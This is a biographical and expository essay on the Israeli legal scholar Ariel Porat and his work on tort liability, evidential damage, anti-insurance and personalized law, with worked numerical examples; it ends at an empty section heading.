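# Ariel Porat: Legal Scholar and President of Tel Aviv University

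## Porat's legal training and academic career

Ariel Porat is an Israeli scholar of private law, which governs dealings between people and companies rather than dealings with the state. He has been president of Tel Aviv University since 2019. With Omri Ben-Shahar of the University of Chicago, he wrote the main book on personalized law, meaning law whose commands, protections or defaults vary with data about each person. In an example from University of Chicago Law School's *What If We Each Had Our Own Laws?* (2022), an inexperienced driver crossing an unfamiliar city in the rain would have a lower speed limit than a safe driver on a familiar route in sunshine. Porat admits that the idea has a "science fiction" feel, but it grew out of decades of fairly technical work on who should pay for accidents and broken contracts.

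### Law as a first degree

Israelis study law as undergraduates, whereas American law students must first finish a degree in another subject. The law degree at Tel Aviv University now takes three and a half years, according to the university's *Program Description*, and first-year students take contracts, torts, criminal law and constitutional law. (A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for compensation.) Entering the profession requires a bachelor of laws degree, or LL.B., from an authorized institution, an internship, and a pass in the bar association's licensing examinations, according to Zer-Gutman (2017) in *Israel*. Hilai, in *Final approval*, reported that the Knesset, Israel's parliament, had permanently set the internship at 12 months instead of 18.

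Porat trained when Israel had far fewer law schools and lawyers. Zer-Gutman recounts that new and mostly private law colleges increased the number of law schools from 3 to 14 from the 1990s on, and that the number of lawyers rose from 10,697 in 1990 to 46,515 in 2010.

Porat began studying law after five years as an officer in 8200, an army intelligence unit. Tel Aviv University's *Prof. Ariel Porat*, which includes his CV, dates his LL.B. to 1979–1983 and ranks him first in a class of 105. He interned in the civil department of the government attorney's office in Tel Aviv, where he often appeared in court and enjoyed it. He had not planned an academic career. In Tel Aviv University's *Interview with Prof. Ariel Porat* (2014), he recalled thinking that academic life was too solitary for a sociable person, and he was still unconvinced about it when he finished his doctorate.

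Porat earned that doctorate on a "direct" track, which lets strong graduates go from the first degree toward the doctorate without completing a separate master's. The ordinary route at Tel Aviv today, according to the university's *Admissions*, requires a master's degree in law (LL.M.) and a master's thesis or its equivalent. Hebrew University's *Ph.D. Programs* describes a direct track in Jerusalem that is open to honors graduates in the top fifth of their year. They register at first as master's students and have one year to complete 24 credits of preparatory courses with an average of at least 88. Those who succeed prepare a research plan and then a dissertation, which two anonymous referees judge. Tel Aviv's rules in the 1980s may well have differed in the details, but the general pattern fits Porat's record, which lists "LL.M. studies" from 1983 to 1985, no LL.M. degree, and then the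 direct course for the J.S.D., a research doctorate in law, from 1986 to 1989.

Porat's teachers had trained him in doctrine. Students learned rules from judicial opinions, with almost no theory about what the rules were for. While writing his dissertation under Daniel Friedmann, Porat came across the large American literature on law and economics and began to teach himself the field, which studies legal rules by their effects on incentives and on total costs and benefits.

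Porat spent a postdoctoral year at Yale Law School in 1989–1990. He enrolled in a first-year torts class taught by Guido Calabresi, one of the founders of law and economics and later a federal appeals judge. Porat told Tel Aviv University that this class persuaded him to become an academic and to concentrate on torts and economic analysis. He also attributed his choice of torts to staffing needs, saying that he had preferred contracts as a student but had to teach torts because the Tel Aviv faculty had more than enough contracts teachers when he joined in 1990.

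### Tel Aviv and the Cegla Center

Porat became a lecturer on the faculty in 1990, a senior lecturer with tenure in 1993, an associate professor in 1997, and a full professor in 2001. His most notable post before becoming dean was director of the Cegla Center for Interdisciplinary Research of the Law, from 1997 to 2002. He was dean from 2002 to 2006 and has held the Alain Poher Chair in Private Law since 2006.

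An endowment from Wolf Cegla created the center. Cegla earned a doctorate in international law in Berlin but lost his academic career when he had to flee Nazi Germany. He tried to set up an institute for international law in his new country, but nobody regarded it as a national priority, and he made his money in textiles instead. Tel Aviv University's *About the Donor* dates his endowment to 1987. After his death, his family paid to turn what was then the Cegla Institute into an international center.

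The Cegla Center exists to apply other disciplines to law. Tel Aviv University's *About the Cegla Center* lists political theory, philosophy, economics, sociology and history. The center runs conferences, brings scholars from abroad, funds researchers and supports the faculty's seminars and workshops. Porat had learned law almost entirely from judicial opinions, and the center gave him a chance to offer younger scholars the exposure to other disciplines that his own degree had lacked.

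As director, Porat founded the center's journal, *Theoretical Inquiries in Law*, and was its editor in chief from 1999 to 2003. According to Tel Aviv University's *Events*, scholars from Israel and abroad present unfinished papers at a conference on a chosen theme and revise them after criticism from their peers, and many of the papers appear in the following year's issue. Economics, which is central to Porat's own method, is only one of the disciplines the journal draws on. Tel Aviv University, which has an interest in the journal's reputation, ranks it among the world's leading journals of legal theory. The organizers of the EMET Prize, a major Israeli award, describe it in much the same terms.

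### Chicago

From 2003 until he became president in 2019, Porat was Fischel-Neil Distinguished Visiting Professor of Law at the University of Chicago Law School, a standing appointment with annual visits that he held alongside his job in Tel Aviv. He also taught for shorter periods at Berkeley, Virginia, Columbia, New York University, Toronto and Stanford.

Law and economics largely took shape at Chicago, where the economist Aaron Director taught in the law school from the 1940s. Ronald Coase, who later joined the faculty, argued in a famous 1960 article that harm is usually a joint product of two activities, so the useful question is which arrangement minimizes the total loss. Richard Posner's 1973 textbook then applied economic reasoning to nearly every branch of law. Scholars in this tradition treat liability rather like a price. If a factory must pay for the damage its smoke does, its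 owners will compare that bill with the cost of a filter. The lawyer's job is to work out whether a given rule leads them to the right choice.

The school also expects its professors to be able to study and teach whatever subject is needed. Porat told Tel Aviv University that this custom had affected his research by letting him move between fields, and he gave a handful of articles on criminal law as an example. Two papers he wrote with Saul Levmore of Chicago, on double jeopardy and on plea bargaining, fit that description.

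Levmore was one of several co-authors from the Chicago faculty. Porat wrote with Eric Posner on how courts should add up separate claims and on benefits that offset a harm, and with Daniel Hemel, then at Chicago, on free speech. He also worked with Chicago professors on the research that led to personalized law. He published an article on default rules and big data with Lior Strahilevitz in 2014. He and Ben-Shahar wrote about negligence in 2016 and then wrote the 2021 book.

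### Prizes

In 2014 Porat shared the EMET Prize in law with Yitzhak Zamir, a former Supreme Court justice. Tel Aviv University's *Faculty member, Prof. Ariel Porat, wins 2014 EMET Prize* (2014) puts the prize on a par with the Israel Prize, the state's annual award. The jury cited his "path-breaking research" in tort and contract law and his contributions to the theory of private law and to Israeli law. One example of his contribution to Israeli law is the proposal in his first book that when both parties are at fault for a breach of contract, they should share responsibility for it. Israel's Supreme Court later adopted the proposal.

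In the same year, the Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities elected him a member for life. The Academy, established by a 1961 law, brings together the country's leading scholars and advises the government on research. In its report on the election, the science news site Hayadan credited Porat with making Israeli legal scholarship a leader in the economic analysis of law.

In 2020, the European Association of Law and Economics gave Porat its lifetime achievement award, which recognizes significant contributions to the field, particularly to its development in Europe. He was the first Israeli scholar to receive it, according to TAU Trust's *European Association of Law and Economics recognizes TAU President* (2020). Calabresi, whose first-year class had led him to the field thirty years earlier, was a previous winner.

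### The arithmetic of an accident

Most of the work behind these prizes starts from a small calculation. Negligence is the tort of causing harm by taking less care than the law requires. Courts usually set the required level, called the standard of care, by asking what a reasonable person, imagined as ordinary and prudent, would have done. That test leaves open how much care is enough. Nobody can remove every risk, and never driving faster than five miles an hour would be safe but impractical.

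The economic answer goes back to Learned Hand, an American judge who put it in algebra in a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor. Let B be the burden, or cost, of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. P × L is the expected harm. If the precaution would remove the risk completely, the law should require it when

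B < P × L

Suppose a shopkeeper can put down a $10 mat on a wet floor. Without the mat, there is a 20 percent chance that a customer will slip and suffer a $100 loss. The expected harm is 0.2 × $100 = $20, which is more than the cost of the mat, so a shopkeeper who leaves the floor bare is negligent. If the mat cost $30, leaving the floor bare would not be negligent, and a customer who slipped would have no claim.

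Few precautions remove a risk altogether, so the comparison is between the cost of a precaution and the *reduction* in expected harm it brings. Suppose the mat only cuts the chance of a fall from 20 percent to 5 percent. Expected harm drops from $20 to $5, a gain of $15, so the mat is worth buying at $10 but not at $17. Economists make the same point in terms of social cost, which is the cost of precautions plus the expected harm that remains. Social cost is $20 with no mat, $15 with the $10 mat, and $22 with the $17 mat. The test selects the option with the lowest social cost.

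Liability is supposed to make people act on this calculation even if they care only about their own money. A shopkeeper who will never have to pay for a fall saves $10 by not buying the mat that removes the whole risk. One who must pay $100 whenever a customer falls on a negligently bare floor can expect to pay $20 on average, and so buys the mat. But the incentive depends on the expected payment being right. If only one injured customer in four could prove what had happened, it would fall to $5, and the shopkeeper would save money by leaving the floor bare. A good deal of Porat's work on torts concerns cases in which the expected payment is too low or too high.

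Critics of the test note that courts seldom have figures for the probability of an accident or the size of the loss, and that some losses, such as a death, have no obvious price. Some philosophers object more deeply, because they see tort law as a way for one person to put right a wrong done to another. On their view, a customer with a broken wrist has a claim because the shopkeeper wronged that customer, whether or not the judgment lowers the total cost of accidents. Porat's scholarship mostly stays on the economic side of this dispute.

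Contract law also distinguishes default rules from mandatory ones. A default rule applies unless the people concerned choose something else. If a contract for the sale of a table does not fix a place of delivery, the law supplies one, but the parties can agree on another in writing. Similarly, the law divides the estate of anyone who dies without a will. Defaults matter a great deal because people often leave such things unsettled. The parties to a contract cannot waive a mandatory rule. If the law gives consumers a right to cancel that sellers cannot exclude, a clause giving up the right has no effect, even if the consumer has read and signed it.

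All these rules normally treat people alike, though people differ. A precaution that costs one person $10 may cost another $30, and the usual division of an estate may be what one person would have wanted but wrong for another.

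## Liability, proof and incentives in Porat's tort and contract work

A shopkeeper has a reason to cover a wet floor only if a customer who falls can prove what happened. Porat and Alex Stein worked for several years on cases in which the defendant's own carelessness leaves the injured person unable to prove what happened. Stein, then an evidence scholar at the Hebrew University, has been a justice of Israel's Supreme Court since 2018.

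### Evidential damage

Claimants in a civil trial normally have to show that their version of events is more probable than not, so a claimant with a 51 percent probability of being right recovers in full and one with 50 percent recovers nothing. The rule does little harm when the errors on each side roughly cancel out. It does more harm when the unknown fact is whether the defendant's negligence caused an injury at all, because often nobody can ever find out.

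*Liability Under Uncertainty* (Porat and Stein 1999), the working-paper text of a 1997 article, describes a patient who needs urgent surgery. Prompt surgery would give a 75 percent chance of recovery, but the doctors negligently delay and the chance drops to 25 percent. The patient does not recover. Out of 100 such patients, 25 would have stayed ill even with prompt surgery, and another 50 stay ill because of the delay. Nobody can tell which group this patient belongs to, and the doctors are at fault for that because prompt surgery would have shown whether the patient could recover.

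If the judge requires evidence about the particular patient, all 75 claims fail and the hospital pays nothing for the 50 lost recoveries. If the judge accepts the statistics, the probability that the delay harmed any given patient is 50/75, or about 67 percent, so all 75 receive full damages, including the 25 whom the delay did not hurt. But claims can fail even when the judge accepts the statistics. If the delay cuts the chance of recovery from 40 percent to 10, 90 patients in 100 stay ill, 30 of them because of the delay. The probability for each claim is then only one in three, so every claim fails, and a hospital that always treats such patients late never pays damages.

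Porat and Stein's solution is to treat the loss of proof as a harm in its own right. They call it evidential damage, meaning the loss of a person's ability or chance to prove a claim, caused by another's wrongful conduct. The patient cannot show that the delay caused the illness but can show that it took away the means of finding out. In the first example the patient would recover 67 percent of the loss. Across 75 patients the hospital would pay the equivalent of 50 full losses, which is the number it caused. Some courts and scholars had instead treated the added risk as the injury, which would give each of the 75 patients 50 percent and leave the hospital paying for only 37.5. (The arithmetic assumes that the delay did not cure anyone whom prompt surgery would have failed, which seems safe enough here.)

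On this view, evidence is an inference, so people can destroy it without destroying a physical object. In a 1948 California case, two hunters fired carelessly and one of them hit a companion. Because the other hunter had also fired, no one could infer from the wound which of them had caused it, and the court held both liable. In a 1970 California case, a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. A lifeguard might have saved them and, if not, would have seen how they died. The court required the motel's operators to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths, which they could not do.

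Someone who had no part in the original accident can also be liable. In Porat and Stein's example, a van's wheel flies off and injures another driver, and mechanics at a garage later throw away van parts that the injured driver needed to sue the van's driver. But liability requires negligence. If a cleaner throws away an empty bottle from a lawyer's desk without knowing that it is the key exhibit in a lawsuit, the lawyer who left it there is liable and the cleaner is not.

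The doctrine offers two remedies. The first shifts the burden of proof to a defendant who negligently damaged the evidence, so if the remaining evidence is evenly balanced at the end of the trial, the judge finds for the claimant. This is easy to apply, because nobody has to put a value on the missing evidence. But it does not always work, as Porat and Stein explained in a Hebrew article, *The Evidential Damage Doctrine* (1998). If a third party lost the evidence, shifting the burden would penalize the wrong person. If part of the harm plainly had an innocent cause and nobody can separate that part out, the claimant would get too much. Nor does shifting the burden help a claimant when the probability that the wrong caused the harm is below one half. Their example is Israel's treatment of immigrants from North Africa for ringworm in the 1950s, in some cases with radiation. Many later fell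 ill, but the chance that radiation caused any one person's illness might well be under 50 percent. In such a case the claimant can use the second remedy, which is to sue for the evidential damage itself and receive the loss multiplied by the probability that the wrong caused it.

Most lost evidence comes without such convenient statistics. For those cases Porat and Stein measure the damage by what the lawsuit was worth in a settlement:

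damages = settlement value before the loss of evidence − settlement value after it

A judge imagines two negotiations, one before the evidence was lost and one after, between equally rational and equally informed parties who do not bluff. In each, the claim settles for the amount at stake multiplied by the claimant's chance of winning. For the first negotiation, the judge imagines the missing evidence locked in a box that will open if the parties go to trial. If nobody can say which side the contents would favor, the judge puts the chance at 50 percent, so a $100,000 claim was worth $50,000 before the loss. If the surviving evidence gives a 20 percent chance of winning, the claim is now worth $20,000, and whoever lost the evidence owes the $30,000 difference.

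That 50 percent figure is the weakest part of the scheme. It is used because the true probability is unknown, so a claimant whose case was hopeless from the start would profit from it. Porat and Stein admit that the method involves conjecture, but reply that courts already make rough approximations when they assess damages. I would add in their defense that awarding nothing is also a guess, and it always favors the person who lost the evidence.

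Richard Friedman, an American evidence scholar, replied to Porat and Stein in the *Cardozo Law Review*, where their 1997 article had appeared. He agreed that the problem was pervasive and that it was useful to bring its many forms together. But he thought courts should keep choosing from a variety of tools to fit the case, and that a separate tort would usually be a poor choice because it would multiply litigation and draw attention away from the original wrong. He also noticed that Porat and Stein had hedged by counting a shift in the burden of proof as a way of making evidential damage "actionable". The two sides therefore largely agree on cases where the evidence is evenly balanced and the defendant is at fault. The new tort matters most in the cases of the careless garage and the patients with a one-in-three claim, where shifting the burden does not help.

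Porat and Stein expanded the argument into a book, *Tort Liability Under Uncertainty* (2001). Stapleton (2003) reviewed the book and called it "exceptionally lucid, challenging and innovative", but objected that it relied entirely on two theories, deterrence and corrective justice (the philosophers' view of tort law as putting right a wrong). She said this left no room for mixed theories that try to capture the common law's various concerns.

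Israeli judges had reached part of the evidential damage doctrine before Porat and Stein did. In *Kantor v. Mussayoff* (1985), a partly paralyzed man said he had told his doctor about neurological symptoms early enough for surgery to help, while the doctor said the patient had complained only of pain. The doctor had breached his duty to keep proper records, and the court accepted the patient's account partly because the records were fragmentary. The first Israeli judgment to use the term "evidential damage", as far as Porat and Stein knew, was *Nagar v. Wilensky*, an appeal from the late 1980s. The Supreme Court has been warier of awarding damages in proportion to the probability of causation. In *Carmel Hospital v. Malul* (2010), an enlarged panel declined to make such damages generally available when medical causation is uncertain.

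A similar pattern appears in Florida. In *Saunders v. Dickens* (2014), a neurologist had failed to diagnose a compressed spinal cord, and a surgeon testified that he would not have operated even with the right diagnosis. The Florida Supreme Court held that the neurologist could not escape liability through such testimony. Stein wrote in *Evidential Damage* that the ruling came very close to recognizing the doctrine. But he is not a neutral reader, and the court framed its decision in terms of what a claimant has to prove. Judges seem fairly comfortable with the burden-shifting half of the theory, but much less so with the separate tort.

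### Misaligned risks

When victims cannot prove causation, wrongdoers pay for less harm than they cause. In *Misalignments in Tort Law*, Porat (2011) looked for other cases where damages differ from the harm done. He starts from what he calls the alignment principle, under which courts award damages for the same risks they counted when setting the standard of care. If they awarded less, a selfish person might find it cheaper to pay damages than to take care.

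Porat finds five departures from the principle, including one that involves the difficulty of proving causation and another that concerns lost income. Courts expect drivers to take the same care in rich and poor neighborhoods, but the damages they award depend heavily on what the victim earned. In Porat's example, the expected harm is 15 for high-income pedestrians and 5 for low-income ones, and a uniform standard requires drivers to spend up to 10 on precautions. Drivers in the rich neighborhood spend the 10 and avoid liability. Drivers in the poor neighborhood spend no more than 5, because paying damages is cheaper than complying, so poor pedestrians get less protection. Porat thinks this may be an unspoken compromise between efficiency and distributive justice.

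A factory staircase without railings illustrates a third departure. Railings would cost 80 and reduce the expected harm to able-bodied workers by 30 and to disabled workers by 60. The total benefit of 90 exceeds the cost, so the employer should install them. But a court may reason that the employer was negligent only because disabled workers were present, and refuse damages to an able-bodied worker who falls. The employer's expected liability is then 60, which is less than the cost of railings, so it does not install them and the disabled workers are left unprotected too.

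In these cases wrongdoers pay too little, at least to some of the victims. In Porat's medical example, the wrongdoer pays too much. A doctor must choose between two treatments that cost the same and benefit the patient equally. Treatment A carries a 1 percent chance of a harm of 50,000, an expected harm of 500. Treatment B carries a 1 percent chance of a harm of 40,000, an expected harm of 400. Choosing A is therefore negligent, and if the harm from A occurs, the doctor owes 50,000.

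But the mistake increased the expected harm by only 100. If the doctor makes it 100 times, on average one patient suffers a harm of 50,000 from Treatment A, and another escapes the harm of 40,000 that Treatment B would have caused. The net damage is 10,000, but the doctor pays 50,000, because courts count the avoided risk when deciding whether the doctor was negligent and ignore it when assessing damages. Porat would set the damages at 10,000.

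This would not matter if judges and doctors never made mistakes, because a doctor who made the right choice would owe nothing. But suppose B costs 150 more to administer than A and its extra safety is worth only 100, so A is the right choice. A court may still wrongly find a doctor who chooses A negligent, in which case the doctor's expected bill is 500. If the chance of such an error exceeds 30 percent, a doctor who bears the extra cost will prefer B (0.3 × 500 = 150). A doctor who can pass the 150 on to the patient will prefer B at any chance of error. Under Porat's rule the expected bill could never exceed 100, so a doctor who bears the cost would have no reason to choose B.

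Porat sees the same pressure behind some caesarean deliveries. Injuries during a vaginal birth often lead to lawsuits, while the harms of an unnecessary caesarean are often small or appear years later, when they are hard to trace. An obstetrician who fears a lawsuit may therefore operate when the patient would be better off without surgery.

The obvious objection is that the injured patient has lost 50,000 and gets only 10,000, even though it is 99 percent certain that this patient would have suffered no harm under Treatment B. Porat accepts that corrective justice favors full damages. But he replies that patients, before they know how things will turn out, should prefer a rule that gives doctors better incentives, because patients bear most of the burden of defensive medicine. I find this fairly persuasive where the same patient faces both risks, but much less so in his other example, where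 a driver speeding a wounded passenger to the hospital hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian would lose four-fifths of the damages because somebody else benefited. As a possible compromise, Porat suggests limiting the rule to cases where both risks fall on one person.

Other critics rejected the whole approach. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman replied in *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments* (2012) that Porat's arguments revealed "problems in his understanding of the tort of negligence" rather than in negligence law. Coleman left the economics for others to judge, so his objection does not address the arithmetic about doctors and drivers. It does bear on Porat's further claim that corrective justice also calls for alignment, for which Porat had cited Coleman's own book. The torts scholar Mark Geistfeld argued that misalignment is the governing principle. He pointed to fatal accidents,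 where people must take care not to kill but usually owe no damages for the victim's lost enjoyment of life. Porat conceded the example but denied that it amounted to a principle.

### Anti-insurance and the work with Cooter

The fifth misalignment came from earlier work with Robert Cooter, an economist at Berkeley's law school. For example, a driver who slows from 30 to 25 miles an hour loses time worth 10, but reduces the risk to other people by 8 and the risk to the driver by 7. Slowing down is worthwhile because the total reduction in risk, 15, is greater than the 10 lost. But a court that looks only at the risk to others will compare 10 with 8 and find no negligence. The driver, who expects no liability, compares 10 with 7 and keeps going at 30.

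Cooter and Porat would have courts count both risks. Subtracting the driver's own benefit from the burden of slowing down gives the same result, because the remaining burden of 3 is less than the expected harm of 8 to others. Counting both risks therefore need not mean punishing people for endangering themselves. Israel's Supreme Court accepted the argument in a 2001 case about a bus company that had failed to protect its passengers from criminals. The third *Restatement of Torts*, an influential American summary of the law, also adopts it.

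The two men collected their joint work in *Getting Incentives Right* (2014). One unusual idea in the book, anti-insurance, concerns contracts in which both sides can help prevent a loss. Suppose a new roof has a 10 percent chance of leaking and doing 1,000 of damage, so the expected loss is 100. The builder can spend 30 on better seals, and the homeowner can spend 30 on clearing the gutters. Each step cuts the chance of a leak by four percentage points, which reduces the expected loss by 40, so both should spend the money.

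If the builder and the owner split any loss equally, neither will spend 30 to prevent a loss of 40, because each would save only 20. If the builder pays for everything, the builder has the right incentive but the owner has none, because full compensation works like free insurance. If the owner bears the whole loss, the owner has the right incentive and the builder has none. Both need to face 100 percent of the loss, which is impossible when they divide a single loss between them.

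The solution is to bring in an outsider, the "anti-insurer". The owner bears the damage without compensation, and the builder pays the anti-insurer an equal sum. The builder and the owner now each stand to lose 1,000 from a leak, so each saves 40 in expected losses by spending 30 on precautions, and both take care. The chance of a leak falls to 2 percent. The anti-insurer can therefore expect to receive 20, and will pay up to 20 in advance for the contract. If the builder and the owner split that payment, each has an expected cost of 40 (30 for the precaution, plus 20 for the remaining risk, minus 10), compared with 50 under equal sharing with no precautions. The contract gives both parties more reason to be careful by adding to their risk, whereas ordinary insurance does the opposite.

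Anti-insurance is also easy to evade. After a leak, the builder owes the outsider 1,000 and the owner is out of pocket by 1,000. If the outsider cannot easily learn about the leak, the builder can offer the owner 500 to keep quiet. Each then loses 500 instead of 1,000, and the outsider gets nothing. If they foresee this bargain from the start, their incentives are the same as under equal sharing. The outsider also profits from leaks, so the parties would not want one with access to the roof. Many people would also pay to avoid a risk of 1,000, which is why they buy ordinary insurance. Anti-insurance therefore needs losses that an outsider can observe and parties who can bear them, a combination that is probably rare. It still helps explain why sharing a loss weakens each party's incentive to avoid it.

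Porat also argued that people who confer unrequested benefits should sometimes be able to charge for them, because people who are liable for the harm they cause but unpaid for the benefits they provide will provide too few. The difficulty is that the recipients never agreed to buy anything. In contract law, he would reduce the damages of a victim who shared the blame for a breach, but only where the victim could have cooperated, or avoided relying too heavily on the promise, with little effort or expense, as when a homeowner ignores a builder's simple question about where the pipes run.

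## Personalized law: the work with Strahilevitz and Ben-Shahar

In his work with Stein and Cooter, Porat mostly assumed that a legal rule is the same for everyone it covers. From 2014 on, he and two colleagues from his visits to Chicago questioned that assumption. He started with default rules, where the stakes are lowest because anyone who dislikes a default can replace it.

### Default rules and disclosure

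*Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (2014), by Porat and Strahilevitz, opens with the fixed formula for dividing the estates of people who die without a will. Among people who do write wills, 55 percent of married fathers leave everything to their spouse, compared with 34 percent of married mothers. A likely reason is that widowers remarry more often than widows and may spend the inheritance on children from the second marriage. Any single formula will therefore be wrong for many people, and most people leave no will to correct it.

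Porat and Strahilevitz preferred a finer method than setting one default for men and another for women. Their method relies on people they call "guinea pigs", a small group who receive a great deal of information about the possible terms and plenty of time to choose among them. Everyone else then gets the terms chosen by the guinea pigs whose personality, background and past behavior most resemble their own. For inheritance, the guinea pigs are people who wrote wills. When someone died without a will, a court would find the guinea pigs whose traits and shopping habits matched that person's and divide the estate as they had divided theirs.

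Ian Ayres had argued in 1993 that the law could tailor defaults to the parties or the market, and Cass Sunstein wrote in 2013 that personalized defaults were "the wave of the future". Porat and Strahilevitz credited both, but pointed out that Sunstein had not explained how courts would apply such rules, and they proposed using the guinea pigs to solve that problem.

The method assumes that people who write wills want much the same things as similar people who don't. Porat and Strahilevitz admitted that this needed testing, since people who die without a will tend to be younger and poorer. In 2023 papers, Yair Listokin and John Morley avoided the problem by surveying people directly. Women, Black respondents and people with less money or education wanted to leave less to their spouses and partners. So preferences vary in predictable ways, but an algorithm trained only on wills would give too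 much weight to the preferences of the kind of people who write them.

In *Big Data and the Modern Family* (2019), which Jotwell also reviewed, Shelly Kreiczer-Levy further objects that inheritance is about relationships, and a profile of one person captures only one side of them. Hirsch (2025), in *Beyond Privity of Blood*, proposes a much simpler rule, under which a share of certain estates without a will would go to charitable causes the dead person had supported. A court could apply this rule from a record of the person's donations, without inferring their character.

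Porat and Strahilevitz also wanted to personalize disclosure, the warnings and other information that the law requires firms and doctors to give. Few people read a long leaflet in which only one line applies to them, so a pregnant woman would instead see the warnings that matter in pregnancy. In a conference talk, *Personalization of the Law*, Porat (2019) suggested that a hospital could look up whether a patient wants a low, medium or high level of detail about risks, and that doctors who followed that preference might gain protection from liability. Patients also have to understand the warnings they receive, so Toivonen, Ketola and Haapio (2025), in *Transforming Norms*, approach personalized law through plain language and the design of legal documents.

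### The "reasonable you"

Nobody can opt out of negligence law, so personalizing it is a bigger step. In 1837 an English court refused to excuse a man of limited intelligence whose carelessness had caused a fire, saying that a standard based on each person's judgment would vary like "the length of the foot of each individual". Courts have since made exceptions, judging children by their own age, intelligence and experience, and expecting more of a medical specialist than of a general practitioner. But an ordinary adult who is clumsy or slow must still do as well as the reasonable person.

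Ben-Shahar and Porat (2016), in *Personalizing Negligence Law*, would replace the reasonable person with a "reasonable you". Suppose a 65-year-old driving at 35 miles an hour hits a child who ran into the street after a ball. A court now asks whether 35 was a sensible speed for an average driver. Under their proposal, it would ask whether that speed was sensible for this driver, given the driver's record, reactions and other known traits.

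They distinguish skill, which is how cheaply a person can reduce a risk, from riskiness, which is how much danger the person creates at a given level of care. In their example, an accident causes a $100 loss. For the average person, low care costs $6 and leaves a 22 percent chance of an accident, medium care costs $16 and leaves a 10 percent chance, and high care costs $26 and leaves a 2 percent chance. Adding the cost of care to the expected harm gives social costs of $28, $26 and $28 respectively, so a single standard for everyone should require medium care.

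Now suppose that people differ. Skilled people pay half the average cost for each level of care, and unskilled people pay half as much again as the average. Alternatively, everyone pays the same for care, but safe people have half the average chance of an accident and risky people have one and a half times the average. The social cost per person is then:

| Type of person | Low care | Medium care | High care |
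|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | $25 | $18 | $15 |
| Unskilled | $31 | $34 | $41 |
| Safe | $17 | $21 | $27 |
| Risky | $39 | $31 | $29 |

If half the population is skilled and half unskilled, requiring medium care from everyone costs an average of $26 per person. Requiring high care from skilled people, at $15 each, and low care from unskilled people, at $31 each, reduces the average to $23. Tailoring the required care to riskiness also gives an average of $23, with low care for safe people at $17 each and high care for risky people at $29 each.

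Tailoring the standard to skill narrows the gap in what people spend on care. Skilled people spend $8 and unskilled people $24 under the uniform standard, but $13 and $9 under the tailored one. Safe and risky people both spend $16 under the uniform standard, but $6 and $26 when it is tailored to riskiness. Ben-Shahar and Porat accept that fairness counts against this wider gap when people cannot help being risky, for example because they have poor eyesight.

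When people can improve, tailoring the standard to riskiness gives them better incentives than tailoring it to skill. On the same figures, an unskilled person who becomes skilled saves $16 under the uniform standard but has to spend $4 more under a standard tailored to skill, which discourages learning. A risky person who becomes safe saves nothing under the uniform standard and $20 under one tailored to riskiness. This is one reason Ben-Shahar and Porat find riskiness the easier basis to defend.

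They also concede that the $3 saving may be too high. If courts make negligent people pay only for the *extra* harm their carelessness causes, an unskilled person can ignore the medium standard, spend $9 on low care and expect to pay $12 in damages. The total of $21 is less than the $24 cost of complying. Unskilled people would then already take the level of care best for them, and tailoring would help only by requiring more care from skilled people. In the example, this halves the saving to $1.50.

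Charles Korsmo pointed out in 2013 that if less skilled people owe less care, unskilled drivers should apparently be allowed to drive faster and tolerate more distractions than skilled ones. Ben-Shahar and Porat reply that care involves many precautions. A driver who is bad with complicated safety equipment need not use it, but is more dangerous without it and so must take other precautions, such as slowing down. Where only one precaution is available, the court has to weigh low skill against high risk, which could raise or lower the standard of care. This avoids the absurd result but makes the court's job harder, because the same slow reactions may count as low skill in one calculation and high risk in another.

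Drivers also need to know their standard before they set out. Ben-Shahar and Porat argue that personalized law could make this easier, since people know more about their own abilities than about the average person's. That seems right for bad eyesight, but less so for a score that an algorithm calculates from many variables. *Unstable Personalized Law* (2024) adds that a prediction about the same person can change from one version of a model to the next. A cruder system with only high, medium and low standards, which Ben-Shahar and Porat offer as a starting point, would probably reduce this problem without removing it.

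### From consumer contracts to law in general

In April 2018 Porat helped organize the University of Chicago Law Review's *Symposium on Personalized Law*, which covered topics from copyright to criminal procedure. He and Ben-Shahar presented a paper there on mandatory consumer protections, which they published in 2019. Their main example was the right to cancel a purchase for a refund.

A uniform right to return products can fail. Suppose that a careful buyer and a careless buyer would each gain $1 from buying a product without the right. The right is worth $10 to the careful buyer, who seldom uses it and costs the seller $4. It is worth $12 to the careless buyer, who uses it constantly and costs the seller $20. If the law gives the right to both, a seller who charges everyone the same must add $12, the average cost, to the price. The careful buyer then won't buy the product. The seller now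 has to recover $20 from the careless buyer, who won't buy it either. If only the careful buyer has the right and pays $4 for it, both buy the product.

This solution gives nothing to the buyer who values the protection most. It therefore fits poorly with the usual argument for personalized consumer law. Ben-Shahar (2022) makes that argument in *What Is Personalized Law?* by imagining longer cancellation periods for poorer, less educated or more error-prone people. Lawmakers can aim protection at those who need it or at those for whom its value exceeds its cost, and these may be different people.

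In *Personalized Law*, Ben-Shahar and Porat (2021) extended the proposal to law in general. The minimum age for driving or buying alcohol would depend on how reckless each person is likely to be, and borrowers would receive loan disclosures suited to their needs and mental capacity. Criminal penalties would depend on what it takes to deter the offender, according to the abstract of *Personalized Legal Areas*, a chapter of the book. According to UChicago News' *Could personalized laws help create a more equal society?*, Finland already bases traffic fines on disposable income.

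Unlike ordinary legislation, a full system would require lawmakers to state a rule's goals and how much each one matters, analysts to find the personal traits that predict, say, accidents, and an algorithm to turn the goals and traits into a command for each person. The command would have to reach that person in time, perhaps as a speed limit on a screen in the car. For consumer contracts, Porat imagined a shopper giving an ID to a seller, whose computer would retrieve that shopper's default terms. Shoppers could print out their terms, correct their profiles, or opt out. In 2019 he thought default rules for each individual might be feasible in about ten years, and he wanted to begin with the easiest cases.

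People might also change their behavior to get better treatment. Porat told his audience that lenders had found people who put pads under their furniture to protect the floor more careful about repaying loans. The pads stopped predicting repayment once borrowers heard about this, because anyone can buy them for $2. In *Incentive Problems in Personalized Law*, Barry, Hatfield and Kominers (2021) describe a more disturbing case, in which a liver patient starts drinking to move up a queue that puts the sickest first. Ben-Shahar and Porat answer that an algorithm with many variables is harder to fool. More variables help with the furniture pads, but not with the liver patient, who really has become sicker.

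*Personalized Behavioral Regulation Is Here* (2024) argues that the best-developed form of personalized law today may be the personalized nudge, a prompt that steers people without forcing them. Haim Levy suggests that automation could erode the differences in behavior on which personalization depends. For example, personal speed limits would have little use if cars drove themselves.

### Privacy and redistribution

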